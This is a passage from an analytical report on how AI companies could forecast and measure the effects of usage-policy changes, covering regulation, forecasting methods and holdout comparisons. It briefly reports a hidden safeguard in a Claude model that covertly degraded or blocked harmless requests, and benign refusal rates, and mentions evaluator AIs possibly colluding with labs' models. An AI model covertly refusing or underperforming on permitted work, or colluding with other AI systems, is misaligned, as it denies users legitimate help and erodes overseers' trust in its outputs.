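| California's SB 53 (2025) | Within 30 days of a material change to a safety framework for catastrophic risks | Publish the new framework and a justification for the change | Developers of the most computationally demanding models with annual revenue above $500 million |

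The UK law comes closest to requiring a forecast, because a company has to consider the effects of a change before making it. But the company can comply without predicting any numbers. Ofcom, the regulator, advises services in its guidance to rate each kind of illegal content as a high, medium, low or negligible risk. Only the largest services have to publish even a summary of their risk assessments.

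The Online Safety Act wasn't written with chatbots in mind. Ofcom has said the Act covers AI tools that search several websites, or that let users share chatbots or generated content with other users. A chatbot that only talks to one person and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act. In February 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the UK government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

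Article 34 is more relevant to usage policies because it requires companies to consider how their terms and conditions, and the enforcement of those terms, affect the risks. They must also consider the probability and severity of each risk. The law doesn't require them to give a numerical probability, so a company can describe a risk as "moderate", which later events can't prove wrong. Independent auditors check compliance, and companies must eventually publish their assessments.

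ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, according to OpenAI, far above the threshold of 45 million. The duty applies only after the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate this one. Even after designation, a rewritten usage policy wouldn't necessarily require a new assessment between the yearly ones. That requirement applies to new features with a critical impact, and changing "learn" to "suspect" in an enforcement clause would hardly qualify.

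SB 53 applies to the largest AI developers, but it mainly covers their safety frameworks. When such a developer releases a new model, it also has to publish the general restrictions on the model's use, but it doesn't have to justify later changes to those restrictions. It does have to publish a reason for changing its safety framework, but the reason can be as general as the one OpenAI gave for its latest usage policy, and the developer can publish it after the change.

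None of the three laws requires a company to make a numerical forecast or to compare its expectations with the results later. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 probably wouldn't have triggered any of these laws' duties about changes. It had little to do with illegal content, it wasn't an obvious systemic risk in the European sense, and it enforced a commercial restriction without changing the company's safety framework.

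Legislators could close much of this gap with a small amendment to SB 53 requiring the published justification to include at least one measurable prediction and a date for reporting the result. The same requirement could apply to usage policies.

### Rules that can't wait

If criminals have found a way to use a chatbot for a new kind of fraud, every day a company spends on an assessment gives them another day to commit it. People can also demand better evidence as a way to delay action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how industries did this with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and they worry that AI companies will do the same. Inside a company, a sales team that dislikes a new restriction could keep asking for a more careful forecast.

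Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost little.

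A duty to forecast is a process rule that requires a company to record what it expects, even if it lacks strong evidence that a restriction will work. A company that knows very little can register a range of 5% to 40% and go ahead. Requiring someone to approve the forecast first would cause serious delay, so nobody should have that power. Many changes already involve a wait, and the notice that Anthropic and OpenAI gave of their latest policies left plenty of time to write down a few predictions.

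Governments have exemptions for emergencies. US agencies can skip the usual public comments if they have good cause, and the European Commission can skip an impact assessment when it has to act urgently. The risk is that governments will claim urgency when there is none. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals, including one to weaken companies' sustainability reporting duties. The Commission had claimed urgency without justifying it well enough. An AI company that registers a forecast late should therefore have to state why the rule couldn't wait. It should also keep the review date, since rushed rules are probably the most likely to go wrong.

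Size thresholds exempt trivial changes from the full analysis. In the US, that analysis generally applies to rules with an annual effect of at least $100 million. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power in AI regulation, even though these are poor measures of risk. A process rule applied to the wrong company creates some unnecessary paperwork.

A threshold based on the expected effect of a policy change would be easier to abuse, because the company would have to forecast the effect to decide whether it needed to publish a forecast. It could predict a tiny effect and publish nothing. A simpler test would be whether the company announces the change to its users in advance. That would exempt spelling corrections and most small clarifications but cover both autumn 2026 rewrites. A company might respond by announcing fewer changes, but anyone can compare the old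 and new texts, as Rijo did, and ask why there was no forecast.

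## Who should forecast: staff, outside panels, Delphi groups or AI models

In the invented template for campaign messages, the lab gave a 90% probability that its app would decline 2.0% to 3.0% of benign election requests after the change. The staff who chose that range knew that a draft of the safeguards had declined 2.4%, and they may also have known that a new model was due in April. But they had worked on the rule for months and wanted it to succeed. Outside forecasters would have no stake in the rule, but they would know about the new model only if someone told them.

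### How well staff predict their own changes

Technology companies test thousands of product changes a year by giving each change to randomly chosen users while others keep the old version. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that about two-thirds of promising ideas at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve the metric they targeted. In search engines, where earlier teams had already found the easy improvements, 80% to 90% failed. Kohavi (2022) lists success rates of 33% across Microsoft, 10% at Netflix and 8% for Airbnb's search.

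These figures probably understate how well staff forecast. Tests are easy to run, so a team may try an idea that it thinks has a one-in-five chance of success, and it would not be surprised if the idea failed. Companies also define success differently, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) treats the rates as rough estimates.

On the other hand, some of the successes are flukes. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work, and its tests detect 80 of those. At the usual statistical threshold, about 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also look like improvements, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

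Teams overlook good ideas too. Staff at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave low priority to a small change in how it displayed ad titles. The change took days to code and turned out to be worth over $100 million a year.

A policy team can test a classifier before a change, but it has to predict how people will respond. The best evidence on how well people make such predictions comes from "nudge units", government teams that use reminders, clearer letters and similar measures to try to change people's behaviour. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 126 randomised trials by two American units, covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, mostly academics and practitioners, to predict that average.

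| Forecasters | Median forecast, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 5.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 |
| Nudge unit staff | 1.95 |
| Actual average | 1.4 |

The nudge-unit staff were by far the most accurate, even though their units apparently had no systematic estimate at the time. But they did badly on nudges in academic journals, predicting 3.3 points when the published average was 8.7. Each group seems to have extrapolated from the trials it knew. The academics had read the journals, which mostly publish successes, while the nudge units had kept records of all their trials, including failures.

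This is encouraging for staff forecasts, but only if staff have seen the results of many earlier changes. An AI company that has never measured the effects of its rules can't expect its policy team to have learned much from them. The nudge staff were also predicting an average over many trials, which is less personal than predicting the success of their latest project. And it's unclear whether the forecasters as a whole could tell which nudges would work best, because the correlation between predicted and actual effects was weak enough to be chance, though the sample was only 14 examples.

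In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope found that relevant experience didn't make forecasts more accurate. They paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under various incentives, and asked 208 academics to predict the results of 15 of these treatments. Academics who had used such workers before did no better than the rest, and neither did the more senior or more cited ones. The mean forecast, however, beat 96% of the individual forecasts. A company should therefore ask several people and take the average or median, rather than rely on the head of the policy team.

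Another way to combine staff opinions is an internal prediction market. Employees trade contracts that can pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In 2015, the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published a study of such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the companies' own experts. Google's markets were too optimistic about Google, but biases like this generally shrank as traders gained experience.

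A prediction market needs enough traders, and a question about refusals of election requests might attract only six. Abaluck suggests that labs give employees seed money that they must trade with. The company would also have to exclude anyone who can affect the outcome, such as the reviewers who decide appeals.

### Forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent the following decades collecting and scoring experts' predictions. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world events, updated them as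 the news changed, and received scores once the outcomes were known.

The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to take about an hour of training in probability and common biases, and others to work in teams. According to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

After the first year, the project picked the best 2% of its 2,800 volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, whereas nearly all would have dropped out if their scores had been pure luck.

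The project combined its volunteers' forecasts by averaging their probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moving the result away from 50%. A common formula for the last step turns an average of *p* into *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 2, a 70% forecast becomes about 84%. This makes sense if ten people each say 70% because of different evidence, since someone who had all ten pieces of evidence would be more confident than any of them. An AI company shouldn't do this with its staff's forecasts, because employees who have all read the same test report are relying on the same evidence.

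The project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

Public prediction markets also do well on world events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Superforecasters can still be more accurate. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, on the day before the election, their forecasts for 16 races had a smaller error than those of Polymarket, a large prediction market, however the undecided Alaska race turned out. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions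 and did the scoring itself, and 16 races on one day is a small sample.

#### From world events to a company's own figures

Superforecasters have done worse on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

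The ranking doesn't hold for every question. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Forecasts of 2025 benchmarks were better than Todd's summary might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median survey forecast was basically right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

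A refusal rate is a more ordinary thing to forecast than the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, so some of the superforecasters' habits should carry over. They look for base rates by asking what usually happens after similar changes, and they don't make their ranges too narrow.

But a base rate can mislead in a company changing as fast as Anthropic. Before its bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, its staff may have known about a wave of fake accounts or a new detection system, which general forecasting skill wouldn't reveal. Nobody seems to have published a study directly comparing superforecasters and staff on a company's internal figures, so it's unclear which group would forecast better with the same data. The nudge study suggests that familiarity with the setting matters a lot, but the key-pressing study suggests it may not.

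### Delphi groups

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine experts' opinions without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. The experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise their answers. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, usually after two to four rounds.

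Suppose seven experts estimate the benign refusal rate under the new campaign rule. Their first-round estimates are 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 6%, with a median of 2.5%. The facilitator then tells the group why one expert said 6%. The new rule still prohibits messages to named individuals, so the model may refuse to draft an ordinary letter from a politician to a constituent. Several experts hadn't thought of this. Their second-round estimates are 2%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5%, 4% and 5.5%, and the median rises to 3%.

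Anonymity matters because the 6% estimate may have come from a junior employee who wouldn't have contradicted the head of policy in a meeting. It also lets the head of policy change an estimate without embarrassment.

The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. Many of the studies were also rather unlike real Delphi exercises, because they used students as the experts and asked general knowledge questions with known answers.

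In a later chapter, Rowe and Wright recommended using 5 to 20 experts with varied knowledge and including the experts' reasons in the feedback. Sharing reasons is important because Delphi can produce agreement even if nobody learns anything. If the facilitator in the example had sent back only the median, the expert at 6% might have dropped to 4% to avoid standing out. The answers would have moved closer together, but the group would have lost its most useful observation. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg argued that Delphi groups reach consensus mostly through pressure to conform to the group's answer. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods.

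Delphi improves accuracy if the people who know least change their answers the most. If the experts all start with the same mistaken assumption, they may agree in the first round, and later rounds will only make them more confident. A company should therefore never present a narrow range of final answers as a measure of certainty.

A recent AI example is FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare published in the *BMJ* in 2025. Over about two years, 117 experts from 50 countries used a modified Delphi process to agree on 30 recommendations under six principles, such as fairness and robustness. A guideline's usefulness depends largely on agreement, since hospitals and developers are unlikely to adopt one that half the field rejects. But the experts' agreement is no evidence of how accurate a Delphi forecast would be, because they weren't predicting anything that later data could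 prove wrong.

An AI company could similarly use Delphi to choose outcomes and list possible side effects before it writes its forecast. The first round would ask an open question, such as "Who might this rule affect by accident?" A panel with a few people who train models might well have warned Anthropic about its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, because only one of them needed to foresee that researchers would start to distrust every poor answer. The experts could then rate each side effect by likelihood and importance, and the company could register forecasts for the top few.

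Delphi is a poor choice for numerical forecasts when good data exist. If the company has rerun 10,000 saved requests through a draft of the safeguards, three rounds of expert opinion probably won't add much. Each round can also take a week or more, so three could use up most of the month or so of notice that Anthropic and OpenAI gave for their latest policies.

### AI models

AI models can forecast within minutes, and they improved quickly in 2026. The main comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which continually tests models on questions whose answers aren't yet known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI had the best system, with xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The institute had earlier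 extrapolated that models would reach parity in November.

About half of each system's score comes from questions that a computer generates from series of data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A question like "Will the share of successful appeals be above 10% next half-year?" is fairly similar to the data questions. By July, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on the early results for those questions. The market questions more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to beat the superforecasters' median on them, by a slight margin.

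"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, but there could still be a modest gap. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and models that answered different questions and adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline, and the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

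On ForecastBench's market questions, models see the current market price and can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw. None, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests. No market gives a price for a company's internal refusal rate on campaign requests, so an AI forecaster would have nothing to copy.

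A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, so a company should use a few AI forecasters with good records rather than as many as it can find.

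*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes two kinds of forecast that are harder than ordinary predictions of what will happen. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some other event occurs, and a causal forecast estimates what difference that event makes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test. Some companies already sell forecasts of the results of each option in a decision, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well causal forecasts work.

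This weakness limits the use of AI models mainly when a company wants to compare a new rule with doing nothing. Once the company has decided on a rule and announced a date, forecasters can take the rule as given, and "What will the refusal rate be on 30 May?" is an ordinary question.

AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI, as humans tend to. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. A company should be wary of AI forecasts about misuse that depends on new capabilities, such as how many people will use the next model for influence operations.

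#### Evaluators inside the lab

Most AI forecasters work from public information. Abaluck's proposal of June 2026 would give AI forecasters read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab. A government agency or an outside body would build several "evaluators" on different models. Each would separately estimate the probability of specific dangers over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and a dashboard would show the results. If the estimated probability of a disaster rose above a set threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing the development of more advanced models. The pause could end once the predicted risk of resuming had fallen far enough.

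Labs would worry about rivals getting their secrets, especially if an evaluator ran on a rival's model. Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. The only outputs would be the probabilities and sealed explanations that regulators could read. He wouldn't tell the labs which models the evaluators used, to make it harder for the evaluators to collude with the lab's own AI systems. He also wants audits to check that the labs provided complete information, with heavy penalties for deliberate concealment.

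Abaluck would first test whether evaluators with inside information beat superforecasters and markets at predicting events more common than disasters, such as the release dates of new models. Until the evaluators had matched superforecasters, he would add human forecasts to theirs. When he wrote the proposal, he judged that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters.

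Forecasts about usage policies would be good practice for such a system because they resolve within months, they depend heavily on internal data, and mistakes are rarely catastrophic. An evaluator could read the draft rule, the classifier test results and the logs of past changes, then give a probability for each outcome in the template. The company wouldn't have to show this material to outsiders.

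The drawback is that outsiders couldn't argue with a probability given without an explanation. If the evaluator put the chance of 250 or more deceptive conversations at 40% and the staff put it at 15%, readers would want to know why. The company could solve this by unsealing the explanation along with the results, after removing anything that would help people break the rule. Making sure the evaluator sees everything is harder, because a company that controls the files can leave out the embarrassing ones. Abaluck's audits and penalties would need legal backing, which a voluntary scheme wouldn't have.

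### Two forecasts from the same information

| Source | Knowledge | Incentive | Cost | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unpublished tests, planned releases and past incidents | They want the change to succeed and can influence some results | A few hours | Good on average effects when they have seen many past results, poor at picking successful ideas |
| Panel of superforecasters | Public information, plus whatever the company shares | They want a good record, but may also want the company to hire them again | Thousands of dollars and a few weeks, by Alexander's estimate | Excellent on world events, too low on AI progress |
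| Delphi group | Varied expertise | Members have little at stake but feel some pressure to agree | Several weeks | Usually better than a simple average, mostly in artificial experiments |
| AI models | Public information, or internal files in a secure environment | They have no career to protect, but the company may have trained them | Low enough to repeat every day | About level with superforecasters on public questions, untested on internal ones |

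No source is best on every criterion, and outsiders can help expose the biggest weakness of staff forecasts. The company should therefore publish a staff forecast next to an independent one that uses the same information.

The company would first compile a file of the old and new rules, the test results so far, the relevant figures for the past two years, and any new models or price changes it plans for the period. At least five employees would then forecast each outcome privately, including some from customer support or appeals who hadn't worked on the rule. The median would be the staff forecast. Three to five outsiders with good forecasting records, one of which could be an AI system, would read the same file and forecast in the same way. If the outsiders asked a question, both groups would get the answer. Neither group would see the other's numbers before submitting its own, and the company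 would publish both sets unchanged before the rule took effect.

Suppose the staff in the campaign example predict 2.0% to 3.0% benign refusals and the outsiders predict 2.2% to 4.5%. Because both groups have read the same file, the difference should come mostly from their judgement and incentives. A result of 3.8% would fall within only the outsiders' range, but one case doesn't prove much. If staff ranges turn out too favourable in ten cases out of twelve while the outsiders' errors fall on both sides, the staff are probably biased. The company and other readers of its forecasts can then correct for that bias.

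If staff keep beating the outsiders, the result would be harder to interpret. Staff may understand the product better, or they may be leaving information out of the file. The company should ask them to explain their best forecasts afterwards. If an explanation depends on a fact that the outsiders never saw, the company should include that fact in the next file.

Averaging the staff and outside forecasts would probably be more accurate than using either one alone, but it would hide their disagreement, which is the most useful thing the company can learn before the rule takes effect. If the staff give a 15% chance that misuse will pass the threshold and the outsiders give 40%, someone should find out why while the company can still change the rule. The company can publish the average as a third figure.

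The outsiders' fee shouldn't depend on what they predict, and ideally someone other than the policy team would choose them. Spending a few thousand dollars on a major rewrite once or twice a year is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. For smaller changes, an AI system could provide the independent forecast by itself. Preferably, the system would run where the company can keep its data private and would come from another developer, since Anthropic could hardly call Claude's forecast of the effects of Claude's own rules independent.

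Staff and outside panelists will probably both consult AI models. If they all ask the same model, their forecasts will agree because they share a source rather than because they reached the same judgment independently, much like those of a Delphi group whose members all started from the same mistake. The record should therefore list the models each group used.

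## Separating the effect of the policy from everything else

In the campaign example, the staff and the outsiders both forecast a level, the share of benign election requests that the app would decline on 30 May. A forecast of the new rule's effect would be the difference between that share and what it would have been on the same day under the old rule. The share under the old rule is a counterfactual, so nobody can look it up.

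The lab's forecast of 2.0% to 3.0% can be correct even if the lab misjudges the effect of its rule. Suppose the new rule lowers refusals from 4.0% by only 0.3 points, but the lab's April model lowers them by another 1.2. The app then declines 2.5% of the requests, which is within the forecast range. The forecast can also be wrong when the rule works as planned, if a model that refuses more often cancels the improvement.

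Levels are still worth forecasting, because users experience them and anyone can check the forecast against one published figure. But only a forecast of the effect tests whether the lab understands its own policy. Such a forecast might read: "On 30 May, the share of saved requests that the app declines will be 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points lower than it would have been with the old safeguards (probability 80%)." The resolution rule must then specify how the lab will estimate the share the app would have declined with the old safeguards.

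### What else happened in 2026

Anthropic's latest policy took effect on 12 November 2026, soon after two events that make its impact hard to measure. The US midterms were on 3 November, and *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported the results the next morning. Anthropic launched its new flagship models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations in its consumer app on Election Day were about elections or voting, compared with 0.51% in the October sample. Election conversations and violations of the election rules probably both fell steeply between early and late November. Most of that fall would have happened without the new policy, because people stop asking how to vote once they have voted. Comparing the two periods could therefore overstate the policy's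 effect.

The new model makes attrition hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 was faster and cheaper than its predecessor and that subscribers got extra Fable usage for the week. If Anthropic used that week as its baseline, many satisfied customers would later appear to have cut their use. OpenAI's revised policy took effect on 20 November, so customers who disliked Anthropic's new rules also had to consider new ones at its main rival.

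Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export control powers to issue the order. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

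A forecast for Fable 5's first 30 days would have included 18 full days when nobody could use it. Anthropic had also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it said "carries real costs for us with customers". A customer who left in June might have objected to the hidden safeguard, the data retention or the blocking of harmless requests, or might have needed a model they could use.

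A good forecaster could have allowed for the election, and Anthropic's staff could have allowed for their own launch, but they were unlikely to have predicted the government's order. A comparison group helps with both predictable and unpredictable events, if they affect it in the same way as the group subject to the policy change.

### Keeping the old safeguards for a random group

The most reliable comparison group is a random holdout. Suppose the lab keeps the old safeguards for a randomly chosen 5% of its users until 30 May. Everything else is the same for them as for other users, including the new model in April. On 30 May, the lab runs its 10,000 saved requests through both versions of the app. The main version declines 340 (3.4%), and the holdout version declines 370 (3.7%).

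Without the holdout, the lab would have reported that its new rule cut refusals by 0.6 points, from 4.0% to 3.4%. But refusals fell by 0.3 points even in the holdout, presumably because of the new model, so the rule's estimated effect is 0.3 points. The lab has missed its forecast of the level, and would have missed the forecast of the effect by even more.

The lab used the same requests for both versions, so it can estimate the effect from just the requests where the versions disagree. If the old safeguards alone caused 45 refusals and the new ones alone caused 15, the difference is 30 requests in 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 points. The true effect is then probably between 0.15 and 0.45 points. With two separate samples, the margin of error would be about 0.5 points, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

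To investigate why the effect was so small when the January draft had looked promising, the lab can run the saved requests through the old model with the new safeguards. Most users had that combination only until April.

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| New model | 3.7% | 3.4% |

The new safeguards lower refusals by 1.2 points with the old model, within the range the lab expected, but by only 0.3 points with the new model. A likely explanation is that the new model declines many messages to groups of voters by itself, even when the classifier allows them. The staff understood their safeguards but not how the next model would behave with them. The effect of the policy therefore depends on the model, so a forecast has to specify the model.

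Fixed prompts make this kind of comparison easy. Before the midterms, Anthropic ran more than 600 election prompts on each of two models. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Both models received the same prompts, so a different mix of questions can't explain the gap.

In a staged rollout, the company applies the change to users in steps, perhaps 5% in the first week, 25% in the second and everyone by the fourth. Users who are still waiting serve as the comparison group, and the company can stop if something goes wrong. The comparison works only if the company picks the early users at random. Companies often start with employees or volunteers, who may be more loyal than other users and ask for different things. A fast rollout also misses slow effects, because there is no comparison group left once everyone has the change.

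### Comparisons without random assignment

If the lab can't assign users at random, it can use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups that were different to begin with. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, uses this method to estimate how primary elections affect what Americans ask Claude. In eight states that held primaries in May 2026, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. In 22 states with later primaries, the share barely changed. The estimated effect is about 0.1 percentage points, an increase of roughly 20%.

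The method assumes that without the primaries, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. Nobody can observe that, but the Free Systems researchers looked for signs that it was false. Related topics such as geopolitics and personal finance didn't rise in the same way in the May states. Of the 210 topics they could study, only two rose more than politics, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only eight states.

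The study also found that Google searches for primaries were already rising in April in states with May primaries, so the primaries had probably affected the "before" figures and made the estimate too low. Announcing a policy change early distorts the baseline for attrition in the same way.

The lab could do something similar by introducing its new safeguards in the United States first and in Canada in June. Suppose refusals fall from 4.0% to 3.4% in the United States and from 5.0% to 4.6% in Canada. If the new model lowered refusals by the same number of points in both countries, the safeguards lowered them by another 0.2 points in the United States. If the model instead lowered refusals by the same percentage in both countries (8%, as in Canada), the United States would have reached about 3.7% without the safeguards, so the safeguards lowered refusals by about 0.3 points. The lab should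 choose between these methods before it sees the results.

An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The company measures an outcome many times before the policy change, extends the trend, and checks how far later figures depart from it. This assumes that the trend would have continued without the policy change and that nothing else changed at the same time. These assumptions can easily fail. For example, tax questions fell from 0.34% of Claude conversations in April 2026 to 0.14% in May, after the filing deadline. If Anthropic had tightened its rules on financial advice on 1 May, a naive analysis would have wrongly attributed this drop of almost 60% to the new rules.

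Several years of data would reveal that pattern, but they wouldn't help isolate the effect of a new model. Fable 5.2 and the November policy arrived in the same week, so it is impossible to tell their effects apart in weekly figures. Anthropic also can't average over many policy changes, because Rijo counted only five versions of the policy since September 2023. If the new rule can wait, the simplest solution is to leave a month between a major launch and a policy change.

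### Staging the enforcement but not the rule

Anthropic's prohibitions apply to all users, and its policy takes effect for everyone on one date. A company could in theory write one contract for 95% of its users and another for the rest, but users would compare their contracts, and those under the stricter one would complain.

Some rules also work mainly through what customers do themselves. The old policy required customers who published automatically generated content to have a human review it and to disclose the use of AI. Rijo found that such content is no longer on the list of high-risk uses. Publishers who read about this may drop the reviews, and Anthropic can't prevent a random twentieth of them from doing so.

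Enforcement is easier to vary than the written rule. In doubtful cases, Anthropic could choose at random between a warning and a short suspension, then count how many people in each group broke the rules again within three months. This would show whether suspensions work better than warnings, but not whether the written rule had deterred anyone.

The same limit applies to attrition in the campaign example. A subscriber who dislikes targeted political messages may cancel in protest, whichever safeguards apply to their account. If 0.5% of subscribers do this in both groups, the holdout will show no effect. Even if subscribers reacted only to the safeguards, a holdout of 20,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points, because about 12% of subscribers cancel or halve their use in any such period.

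Holdouts also raise a question of fairness. When a company loosens a rule, the holdout users still get some refusals that the policy no longer requires, which is a minor nuisance. When it tightens a rule, it knowingly lets those users keep doing what it has just banned, which may be acceptable if the rule covers campaign leaflets but not if it covers biological weapons.

A holdout is usually too small to show how a policy affects rare abuse. If an audit of five million conversations finds about 100 violations of Anthropic's election rules, a 5% holdout will contain only about five of them, which is too few for a difference between the groups to mean much.

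Abusers who can move between accounts are a bigger problem, because they can make a useless safeguard look excellent. Someone might run 100 fake accounts, five of them in the holdout. When a new safeguard starts blocking the other 95, they move all their work to those five. Misuse falls to zero under the new safeguard and rises twentyfold in the holdout, but the total is the same. The company can reduce this problem by assigning accounts that share a payment card or network to the same group, though skilled operators hide such links. Paid testers are a better way to measure a safeguard's effect on people like this.

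### Meta's moderation change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It also wanted to remove fewer posts by mistake. The change is a useful precedent because Meta was already publishing estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules.

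The table combines figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*.

| Quarter of 2025 | Mistakes | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the rise in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cut in half | On Facebook, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | A spike in bullying posts in March, more sharing of violent content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
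| Second | Down more than 75% in the United States since the effort began | Nudity appeared to rise on Instagram | Better measurement |
| Third | About one removal in ten was wrong | Nudity and violent content rose on both services, and bullying rose on Facebook | Largely changes to reviewers' training and procedures |

Violent content rose by between 29% and 50% in the first quarter. Meta accepted that its own change caused part of the rise, but didn't say how much. Its explanations may all be right, but it gave them after seeing the figures. If Meta had predicted a rise to 0.09% before January, readers could have treated the result as an expected downside of allowing more speech. They would have known that something had gone wrong if it had predicted no rise.

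The fall in mistakes is also less impressive because Meta took down less content overall, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes. A company that makes half as many removals will make half as many wrong ones, even if its judgement hasn't improved. The share of removals that are wrong is a better measure, but Meta published it only from the third quarter, so there is no comparable figure from before the change.

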